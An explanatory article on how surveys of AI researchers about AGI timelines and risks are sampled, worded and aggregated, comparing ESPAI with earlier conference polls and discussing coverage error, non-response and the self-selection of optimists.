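# Sampling, anonymity and expert status in surveys of AI researchers about AGI

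## What surveys of AI researchers about AGI measure

Surveys about artificial general intelligence (AGI) ask artificial intelligence (AI) researchers when machines will match or exceed humans across most intellectual tasks, and whether the results will be good or bad. Academics and research groups have run such surveys since at least 2009, and journalists and policy analysts cite them as expert opinion. The single date a survey produces depends on whom the organisers invite, how they define such a machine and how they combine differing answers.

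AI Impacts, a research group, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, calculated from the 2023 answers. That is thirteen years earlier than the 2022 figure. The technology news site VentureBeat ran the result under a headline about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years.

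High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter standard than most people's idea of AGI. It arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", so a machine that did nine-tenths of all office work would not qualify. The organisers told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also asked for "feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive before any employer used it.

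A smaller group of respondents answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL). An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than workers can, and FAOL arrives when this holds for every occupation. The 50% date for FAOL was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. This misreads the FAOL question, which carried the same instruction about feasibility.

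### Whose opinion it is

A survey's target population is the group whose opinions it claims to describe. For ESPAI, that is, loosely, AI researchers. No register of AI researchers exists, so the organisers needed a sampling frame, which is a list of people to invite. They listed researchers who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals and whose email addresses they could find.

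The list a survey samples from does not match the population it is meant to describe, a problem called coverage error. An engineer at a company that keeps its research private may know a great deal about frontier systems but not be on the list, while a biologist who helped with one conference paper is on it. Whether this changes the forecast date for AGI depends on whether the missing people think differently from those on the list, and the survey answers can't show that.

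The response rate, the share of invited people who answer, was 15% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, or 2,778 people. A low rate skews the results only if those who answer hold different opinions from those who do not, which is called non-response bias. For example, if researchers who find the subject silly ignore the invitation, the average answer shifts towards the views of those who take it seriously. AI Impacts roughly quadrupled its sample between 2022 and 2023, but a larger sample reduces only the random error in the average, not any non-response bias.

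The 2047 figure is based on answers from only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents. To keep the survey short, the organisers gave most questions to only some respondents. Because they chose these respondents at random, this makes the results somewhat less precise but adds no bias.

People may also answer differently depending on who can see their answers. A survey is confidential if the organisers know who gave each answer and promise not to tell, and anonymous if nobody can reasonably trace an answer to the person who gave it. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts sent each author a private link and promised to anonymise the results, so the survey was confidential when people answered it, even if the published data are anonymous. Grace and colleagues later checked whether respondents' beliefs varied with public information about them, such as citation counts, which required linking answers to people.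 A respondent with an awkward opinion about an employer's product therefore had to trust the organisers not to reveal it.

### Describing a field, showing a worry, forecasting

How much each of these errors matters depends on what the reader wants from the survey. Someone who wants to describe what the field believes needs a sample that resembles the field. Coverage and non-response errors directly affect such a description, because a claim like "the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of human extinction" includes researchers who were never asked or did not answer.

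To show that a worry exists within the field, a survey needs only respondents who really belong to the field and answer sincerely. Meeting those conditions is not enough to show how common the worry is. In 2023, 38% of respondents, or about a thousand published authors, gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Their answers would still show that the worry exists even if nobody who ignored the invitation shared it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods uses the results this way in reply to the charge that researchers' guesses are worthless. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the answers show that this is false even if every number is a poor forecast.

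For forecasting, respondents don't need to be representative of the field. A handful of people with good judgement about the event would be more useful than ten thousand typical researchers. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and offer the dates as one piece of evidence among several. Critics object more strongly to the extinction figures, as in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. AI Impacts replies that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. That argument supports consulting the survey but hardly justifies planning around 2047.

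### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a number of years, rather than a single year such as 2047. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve F(t) to each person's answers, where F(t) is the probability that HLMI is feasible within t years. They used the gamma family, a set of smooth curves that rise from zero towards one and have two adjustable parameters. For each person, they chose the parameters that minimised the sum of squared gaps, Σ(pₖ − F(tₖ))², over the three pairs. Two parameters cannot in general fit three points exactly, so some curves don't match the person's answers. In *How should we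 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a 90% chance by 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. He refitted everyone's answers with curves that pass exactly through all three points, and the overall result hardly changed.

In the last step, Grace and colleagues took the mean of all the individual probabilities for each future year, F̄(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t). This mean curve crosses 50% in 2047.

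The median answer is less affected by extreme answers than the mean. If three researchers give 2%, 10% and 90% for HLMI by some year, the median is 10% but the mean is 34%, mostly because of the 90% answer. Actual survey answers for early dates are skewed in the same way. For HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. For late dates, low answers from a minority of sceptics pull the mean below the median.

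The two methods happen to nearly agree at the 50% mark, so it matters little that Sarma and colleagues call 2047 a median. The survey's other headline result, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, depends more on the choice of method, because that part of the curve is where a minority with short timelines has the most influence.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not give a useful estimate. Some respondents wrote "never", which the organisers entered as 100 million years, so the mean answer to the question about a 90% chance of HLMI was around 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years.

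Grace and colleagues also plot a narrow band around their mean curve to show how far the average might move if they drew another random sample of the same size. Adamczewski worries that casual readers mistake it for the spread of opinion, which is much wider. When he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, the middle half of respondents gave chances of automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%. The band also doesn't account for coverage error or non-response bias.

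### How far the wording moves the answer

Respondents were randomly assigned one form of the question, so the large difference between the two halves of the sample is an effect of the wording rather than the people. When the question fixed the probabilities, the averaged curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years after the survey. When it fixed the years, the curve reached 50% after 34 years. The published 50% date of 2047 combines answers to both forms.

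The raw median answers, which Adamczewski tabulated before any curve-fitting, show the same thing, and show it more starkly for FAOL.

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: median years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: median chance at each date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

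The 17-year gap between the two forms of the question gives a scale for judging other sources of error. If inviting different researchers, or persuading reluctant ones to answer, moves the HLMI date by five years, the change is real but smaller than the effect of the question's form. Comparisons over time are safer, provided that the organisers keep the wording fixed. The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is smaller than the gap between the two forms, but both rounds used both forms, and even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37. Other researchers have also split their samples this way. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gave some respondents fixed dates and others fixed probabilities.

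The gap between HLMI and FAOL is four times as wide, at 69 years, and harder to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Yet in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the FAOL date was more than sixty years after the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know why, but they point to two differences besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisturbed, and the FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, ending with a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That request seems the more likely explanation, because people who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date than people who have been thinking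 about tasks in the abstract.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as framings of a single question and pools the answers. Together with his other changes to the method, this gives a 50% date of 2073. He argues that readers will remember only one number, and will choose it themselves if the organisers don't supply it. Of 20 works he checked that cite the 2023 results, seven reported either date. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He is probably right about readers, but 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory sets of answers, and it hides the contradiction, which is arguably the more important finding. He acknowledges in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter undefined or unstable.

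The wording of a question can change estimates of small probabilities far more than estimates of dates. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower. The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so the result does not show which caused the difference.

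If AI researchers behaved the same way, ESPAI's median of 5% or 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment would mean very little. AI Impacts thinks they probably did not. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny fraction. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than the rest's, whereas an effect of the answer format should be weaker among people who have thought more about the subject. AI Impacts also knew of only one observation of the effect.

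The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks. Karger's graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from all causes when asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million in the other format. This is the leap that AI Impacts finds hard to imagine. The point about reflection is stronger, although people who worry about AI are also more likely to have thought about it.

The "1 in X" format isn't a neutral measure of what people believe either. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing such figures may mistake the larger denominator for the larger risk. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute's request for advice on its next projects, says that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then overestimate its probability.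 A trial that gave AI researchers both formats, with and without the examples, would show how much of the 5% depends on asking for a percentage.

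## Polls at single conferences and comparisons between research communities

The oldest known poll of researchers about human-level machines dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported it in a few lines. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, working in or close to machine intelligence, estimated how long it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at adult human level. Donald Michie worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, and his article grew out of lectures he gave at University College London in November 1972. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe the respondents as participants in those lectures. Michie's account doesn't support this, and it seems unlikely that many American computer scientists attended lectures in London. Nobody has recorded how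 the respondents were recruited. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

Respondents seem to have chosen from five answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the results as 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these as percentages, but the numbers add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly head counts. If so, 29% of those who answered expected human-level machines within twenty years, 31% chose fifty years and 40% chose longer. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

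Michie's poll doesn't support the reputation of early AI researchers for wild optimism. AI Impacts, in *Michie and overoptimism*, argues that his respondents put human-level machines about as many years ahead as respondents did four decades later, although the poll offered so few options that some people who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. Some respondents already worried about machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered a question on this risk called it negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming.

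The next poll of a comparable group came in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the workshop there that launched the field. The audience included every living participant of the original workshop, graduate students funded by the US military research agency DARPA, and a few theoreticians. They used wireless handsets to vote on the earliest date when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 41% were for "never", 41% for more than fifty years, and 19% for an earlier date.

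### AGI-09 and the Oxford winter meeting

Three years later, in March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees of AGI-09 in Washington, the second conference for the small part of the field that works directly on general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists the respondents by occupation: eleven academics (six of them doctoral students), six people leading research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, two researchers at large corporations, an administrator at a non-profit organisation and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

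Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) adapted the questionnaire for *How long until human-level AI?* mainly from a 2006 climate science study in which Morgan, Adams and Keith collected expert judgements of aerosol forcing, the effect of airborne particles on the Earth's energy balance. This kind of study, called an expert elicitation, collects much more information from each person than a show of hands does. For each of four milestones, participants gave a best guess and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success. The organisers then emailed individual follow-up questions, which 18 of the 21 participants answered.

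*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) lists median dates for three of the milestones. The 50% column comes from the participants' best guesses, but at least one participant seems to have meant something other than a 50% chance by "best guess".

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old) | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
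| Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Doing Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The fourth milestone was superhuman intelligence, and participants agreed only that it wouldn't come before the others. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. This participant reasoned that a machine that could do the science would have to hide its superior abilities to pass the test. Another thought that a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

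The most quoted AGI-09 result, 2040, is for passing the Turing test, and participants may have disagreed about what the test involved. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that some of them asked, and that the organisers told them to assume a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one, which a chatbot might pass by trickery. Even an hour of sociable conversation is a much lower standard than doing every human task, so it is risky to compare this date with the 2047 result from the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

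The organisers asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year, but because of a typing error some participants saw $1 billion instead. The dates moved by only a few years, which is hard to interpret when some participants were considering a sum a hundred times smaller than others were. The written comments are more useful. Several participants thought that so much money would slow the work down, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration, and many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Goertzel and colleagues consider these doubts sincere because the doubters would have been among the first to receive the money. That's reasonable, though one would also expect to find people who believe in small dedicated groups at a small specialist conference.

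The 21 respondents disagreed widely about risk. The organisers asked for the probability of an outcome bad for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Four respondents gave more than 60% in all three cases.

Baum and colleagues conclude that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term. In the magazine version, Goertzel and colleagues go further and claim that belief in AGI "just around the corner" is no longer a fringe belief. A poll of twenty-one people at a conference on AGI cannot establish that, because people who share a fringe belief can also hold conferences. Müller and Bostrom list the poll's response rate as unknown and note that it was not anonymous. Goertzel and colleagues add that their results broadly agree with AI@50 and with an online poll of 888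 people by the futurist Bruce Klein. Most of Klein's respondents did expect human-level AI within half a century. But at AI@50, which had the largest share of mainstream researchers of the three polls, 100 of the 123 votes were for more than fifty years or never.

The Winter Intelligence conference, held in Oxford in January 2011, drew a more mixed crowd. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, organised it to bring together philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom handed out a paper questionnaire and got 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

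The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. The middle half of the answers for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought such a machine would never exist, and three more put the chance that it ever would between 50% and 90%.

Six of the respondents were philosophers, eight worked in AI or robotics, eight worked in computer science or engineering, and the rest came from various other fields. Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant differences between these disciplines in their views on who would build such a machine, what it would be like or how it would turn out. With groups this small, only a very large difference would have shown up. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that choosing to attend a weekend conference on machine intelligence predicts a person's views better than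 their discipline does.

Sandberg and Bostrom themselves call the exercise "an informal polling of an already self-selected group" and ask readers to take it with a large grain of salt. They also mention groups of visitors who probably thought alike, so the 35 forms contain fewer than 35 independent opinions. Sandberg was blunter in a post on his blog, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), writing that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular". He noticed that the results resembled those of AGI-09 and Klein, and suggested that people who tend to answer such surveys picture the future similarly. The polls might therefore agree with one another even if none of them is right.

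### Do optimists become AI researchers?

AI Impacts argues for this suspicion in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. A person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and how they interpret the history of technology. Someone who thinks that machines will soon be intelligent has more reason to take up AI than someone who thinks it hopeless. Within AI, the people who choose to work on AGI will tend to be those who think it feasible soon. Both groups would then expect AGI earlier than a random person with the same knowledge would, and AGI researchers would expect it earliest.

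In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of remarks from people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, Sam Freed writes that he wouldn't be in the field of human-like AI if he were not strongly optimistic about the foreseeable future.

AI Impacts estimates that the bias amounts to decades. Its evidence is a collection of public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In that collection, the median AGI researcher expects human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher from outside AGI, and AI researchers expect it several decades earlier than other people. For the years since 2000, the collection has statements from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. Adding or removing one forecaster could move the median of a group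 of six by years.

AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner simply because they know more about it, so a larger collection wouldn't settle the matter. AI Impacts accepts that this explanation is hard to rule out. It also lists two biases, wishful thinking and the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take), that would make AGI researchers' predictions too early even if optimists were no more likely to enter the field.

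Suppose AGI researchers expect AGI G years sooner than other AI researchers do. Leaving other biases aside, G = S + K, where S is the part due to who joins the field and K is the part due to what they know. A survey measures only G. AI Impacts treats G as a probable upper limit on S, which is right if the extra knowledge makes people expect AGI sooner or has no effect. But working on a problem every day can also teach people how hard it is. If that makes AGI researchers expect AGI later, K is negative and S is larger than G.

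Asking several research communities the same questions at about the same time can show whether G really amounts to decades, but it can't separate S from K.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several research communities in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", which is an easier standard than the one AI Impacts later used under the same name. They avoided the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because it would have associated the questionnaire with one camp. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, or ticked "never".

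Müller and Bostrom chose four groups that they expected to disagree. The AGI group had attended two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AGI and one on its impacts, and most of its members did technical work. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Its members were mostly theorists, many of them critical of grand claims. One keynote speaker at that conference was Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher best known for arguing that AI would fail. EETN is the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 was the hundred most cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

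| Group | Invited | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| EETN | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

AGI attendees give the earliest median 50% date, as AI Impacts would predict, but their lead is eight to ten years rather than two decades. The median 10% dates are nearly the same across groups. The lead at 50% disappears when comparing means, which are 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for TOP100, though a few very late answers distort these.

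Readers who rely on a summary may miss this gap. The table in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for TOP100, but these are the dates for all respondents combined. Anyone comparing groups in that table would conclude that the most cited AI researchers and the attendees of an AGI conference had the same 50% date.

The groups differed more on what would follow human-level machines than on when they would arrive. The median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within thirty years of reaching human level was 90% in the AGI group and 50% in TOP100. The AGI group put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, described as an existential catastrophe, at 24% on average, against 8% for TOP100 and 6% for the Greek association. In the AGI group, 46% considered whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) a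 promising route to human-level machines, while nobody in TOP100 did. The AGI conferences therefore seem to have attracted people who shared a whole set of ideas, not only the expectation of an early date.

Müller and Bostrom counted people who belonged to two groups once in each, so the total of 170 in the "All" row, which is exactly the sum of the four groups, is probably higher than the number of people who answered. The row's averages also exclude "never" answers. This hardly matters at the 50% mark, where seven people chose "never", but 28 chose it at the 90% mark. Counting those 28 as later than any year would move the 90% median from 2075 to a somewhat later year, which about 60% of the dated answers precede.

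Some respondents questioned the sample from the start. J. Mark Bishop expected an over-optimistic bias unless the organisers drew on a broad range of engineers working in AI. Tom Ziemke objected that most of the questions made sense only to people who believed such machines were possible, and that two required non-believers to assume one would exist. Müller and Bostrom worried about this too and later pressed some non-respondents to answer.

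### How the mix of groups moves the total

AGI attendees made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the Oxford conferences, and Müller had organised the one in Thessaloniki. Those attendees therefore knew who was writing to them, while most of the Greek researchers and highly cited authors probably did not.

The effect on the total is easiest to work out for the risk question, because its results are means, and the mean of a whole sample is just the group means weighted by size. Adding "on balance bad" to "extremely bad" gives 36% for AGI, 35% for PT-AI, 19% for EETN and 21% for TOP100. Weighted by the number of answers, this comes to

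(72 × 36 + 43 × 35 + 26 × 19 + 29 × 21) / 170 = 30.6%,

which matches the 31% that Müller and Bostrom report and describe in their abstract as "about one in three".

The three other groups together average 26.6%. If the AGI group's share of the answers is a, and the other groups keep their relative sizes, the overall average is 36a + 26.6(1 − a) percent.

| AGI attendees' share of the answers | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
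|---|---|
| 0% | 26.6% |
| 20%, their share of the invitations | 28.5% |
| 42%, their actual share | 30.6% |
| 100% | 36.0% |

The large AGI turnout added only about two points to the total, because the PT-AI group, which included many sceptics about progress, gave nearly the same answer. The two conference groups received 36% of the invitations but supplied 68% of the answers. If each of the four groups counted in proportion to the number of people invited, the total would be 25%. If only the Greek association and the most cited authors counted, it would be 20%. None of these is the correct figure for the field, because nobody designed the four groups to represent the whole field together.

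Group medians for dates can't be combined in this way, but the shares of people who gave a particular year or an earlier one can. Müller and Bostrom don't print those shares for each group, so suppose for illustration that 60% of AGI attendees and 45% of everyone else put the 50% date at 2040 or earlier, which is consistent with the published medians. With AGI attendees making up 42% of the answers, the overall share is 0.42 × 60% + 0.58 × 45%, or about 51%, and the median falls no later than 2040. With AGI attendees at 20% of the answers, the share drops to 48%, and the median falls after 2040. Because people favour round years, the median could then jump to 2045 or 2050 even if nobody changed their answer.

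This may be why the published median for all four groups combined was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. A reader who sees "170 experts" and "2040" could easily assume that the date was typical of every group.

### Two later comparisons

Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee ran their comparison at three conferences in the summer of 2018. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) were large general meetings held one after the other in Stockholm. The third, in Prague, was a joint meeting on human-level AI (HLAI) that included that year's AGI conference. They picked attendees at random, asked them to take part and emailed a survey link to those who agreed. From 406 addresses they got 164 complete responses, 119 from Stockholm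 and 45 from Prague.

The response rates in their paper contain an error. It reports completion rates of 37.5% for Stockholm and 50.6% for Prague, which would suggest that Prague attendees were more willing to answer. But 119 of 286 is 41.6%, and 45 of 120 is 37.5%. If the counts are right, the two groups were about equally willing, and this comparison avoids the uneven response rates that complicate Müller and Bostrom's.

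Gruetzemacher and colleagues also avoided AGI terminology. They asked when AI would be able to do given percentages of the tasks people are currently paid to do, as well as a typical human. Some questions allowed a collection of specialised systems, while others required a single broadly capable one. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that a single system would be able to do 90% of these tasks within 32.5 years, and 99% within 50 years.

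They then used regression to compare people at different conferences while holding occupation, region and gender constant. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of years to a 50% chance, so the coefficients translate into ratios. For the single system at 99% of tasks, the coefficient for attending HLAI in Prague was −0.774. If the logarithms are natural, attendees' forecasts were e^−0.774, or about 46%, as long as those of comparable people in Stockholm (28 years rather than 60, for example). For the system at 90% of tasks, the coefficient was −0.687, which makes their forecasts about half as long.

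This gap is much closer to AI Impacts' two decades than the one in Müller and Bostrom's survey is. It was also smallest, and only marginally significant, for the least demanding scenario, in which specialised systems do half of all tasks. This is roughly what we would expect from self-selection, since believing that general intelligence is near should affect forecasts of general systems most. But an expertise effect could produce the same pattern, because people who study general systems have the most relevant knowledge about them.

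Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that attendees of the HLAI conference in Prague were less uncertain, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured uncertainty by the number of years between a person's 10% and 90% dates. If someone halves the time they expect until each date, that interval halves too, so a shorter interval can reflect an expectation of faster progress rather than greater confidence. The coefficients for uncertainty, −0.705 for the 90% system and −0.758 for the 99% system, are almost the same as those for the dates. Relative to how soon they expected these systems, the HLAI attendees were about as uncertain as everyone else.

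Knowing which conference someone attended does not predict their answer precisely either. Conference, occupation, region and gender together accounted for between 6% and 16% of the variation in the 50% dates, depending on the scenario. The rest was disagreement among people who were alike on all four. Individual guesses from the same year also varied widely. In a collection published by the World Economic Forum (2018) that September, Ben Goertzel, of the AGI-09 poll, predicted human-level AI for 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, while Kenneth Stanley, of the University of Central Florida and Uber AI Labs, gave a range of 20 to 2,000 years.

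The other comparison is evidence against the second part of AI Impacts' argument, that AI researchers as a whole are more optimistic than outsiders. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) mainly asked which occupations people thought machines would take over, but also asked when computers would match humans across a wide range of skills. His 200 AI experts had published at either of two general AI conferences. His 101 robotics experts had published at a robotics conference or were fellows of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The 548 non-experts were online readers of an article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players.

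The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues swap the two expert dates, which makes little difference.) The experts' dates were decades later than the readers', whereas AI Impacts estimated a gap of decades in the opposite direction. The survey's gap was wider for a 90% chance, with 2109 for the AI experts and 2060 for the readers. The experts also expected fewer occupations to be at risk over the next two decades than the readers did.

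Walsh suggests that technological barriers may give society more time to prepare than the public fears, which assumes that the experts give later dates because they understand the obstacles. In the earlier equation, this means that K is negative and outweighs S. But the gap in his data could also come from how the non-experts were recruited. People who click on an article about a poker-playing program are already interested in AI, and they had just read about one of its triumphs. They were also self-selected, which makes them a poor substitute for the well-informed random person in AI Impacts' argument. The "others" in the MIRI collection had chosen to make public predictions about AI, and there were only six of them after 2000. Whether AI researchers look like optimists or pessimists therefore depends on which outsiders they are compared with.

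The argument therefore holds up better for AGI researchers than for AI researchers in general. Both surveys that compared AGI-conference attendees with other researchers found that the attendees' median dates were earlier, by about a decade in one and by a factor of about two in the other. It is not known how much of this difference is bias. Finding out would require tracking the same people's forecasts as they learn more, rather than comparing people who know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) partly addresses this for opinions about risk. Its survey of 111 AI safety researchers, academics and industry professionals covered how well they knew the safety literature and how far particular arguments shifted their views.

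### From the conference to the field

A conference poll can be quite informative about the people who attended. Müller and Bostrom heard from 65% of the attendees they approached after the Oxford AGI conferences, a far higher response rate than large surveys of authors achieve. Their poll leaves little doubt that this community took human-level machines by mid-century seriously and expected superhuman ones soon after. Conference polls can also reveal disagreement within a community that looks united from outside, as the AGI-09 poll did on risk. Repeating a poll with the same wording at the same series of meetings could show how attendees' views change. The AGI-09 poll and the 2012 AGI group both gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance, but the first date was for passing the Turing test and the second was for machines doing most professions, so the match may well be a coincidence.

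A conference poll can't show what AI researchers in general think, because it leaves out everyone who didn't attend. Suppose attendees of AGI conferences make up 2% of the field and all of them expect AGI by 2040. The share of the whole field that expects it by then could be anywhere from 2%, if nobody else agrees, to 100%, if everybody does. Polling more attendees wouldn't narrow that range. Pollsters can give more weight to young people's answers when a sample has too few of them, but a conference poll has no answers from non-attendees to weight.

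Combining many small polls doesn't solve the problem either if they repeatedly sample the same community. When AI Impacts made the self-selection argument, 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, by its own count, and around half of those were aimed at AGI researchers in particular, who are a small part of the field. In surveys before 2016 that asked for probabilities, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups of experts, because several of the polls drew on AGI conferences or on people who moved in the same circles. Müller and Bostrom report significant overlap between the respondents at AGI-09 and those at the Oxford winter meeting.

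## Surveys that invite every author at chosen venues

A conference poll misses people who didn't attend. AI Impacts avoids this problem by recruiting from publications. For each round of ESPAI, the organisers choose leading AI conferences and journals, list the people who published there in the previous year and email them individually. They therefore invite people who work on image recognition and would never travel to a meeting on AGI, as well as people who think about AGI every day.

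### From papers to answers

Grace and colleagues chose six venues for the 2023 round. Three are machine learning conferences: ICML, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Two more, IJCAI and the AAAI conference, cover AI in general, and the sixth is the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR).

Papers published there in 2022 yielded about 21,800 names. The organisers searched for email addresses in those papers, in other AI publications and elsewhere, and found 20,066. They first emailed everyone to announce the survey. Then they offered $50 (or an equivalent donation to charity) to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The response rate was much higher in the paid group, so they offered the money to everybody, including the unpaid group. The rest of the list got an invitation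 on 15 October and four reminders over the following eight days. The invitation described the topic vaguely so that people's opinions would not affect whether they took part. The survey closed on 24 October.

Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 didn't work. The 2,778 answers give a response rate of 15% for the remaining 18,459 addresses, but just under 13% for all 21,800 names. The two figures differ because the organisers could not reach some authors, a small coverage error that the 15% rate doesn't reflect.

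The last step is to remove people who were invited by mistake. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts received 2,052 answers in the 2024 round and removed 472 of them (23%) for this reason, leaving 1,580 to analyse. One likely cause is shared names, since a search for an author's address can turn up a namesake's. For 2023, Grace and colleagues list exclusions for faulty answers, such as probabilities that fall over time, but none for mistaken invitations. If the same proportion of respondents were invited by mistake that year, about 640 of the 2,778 had not published at the chosen venues. Including them would affect the results only if their opinions differed from those of the real authors.

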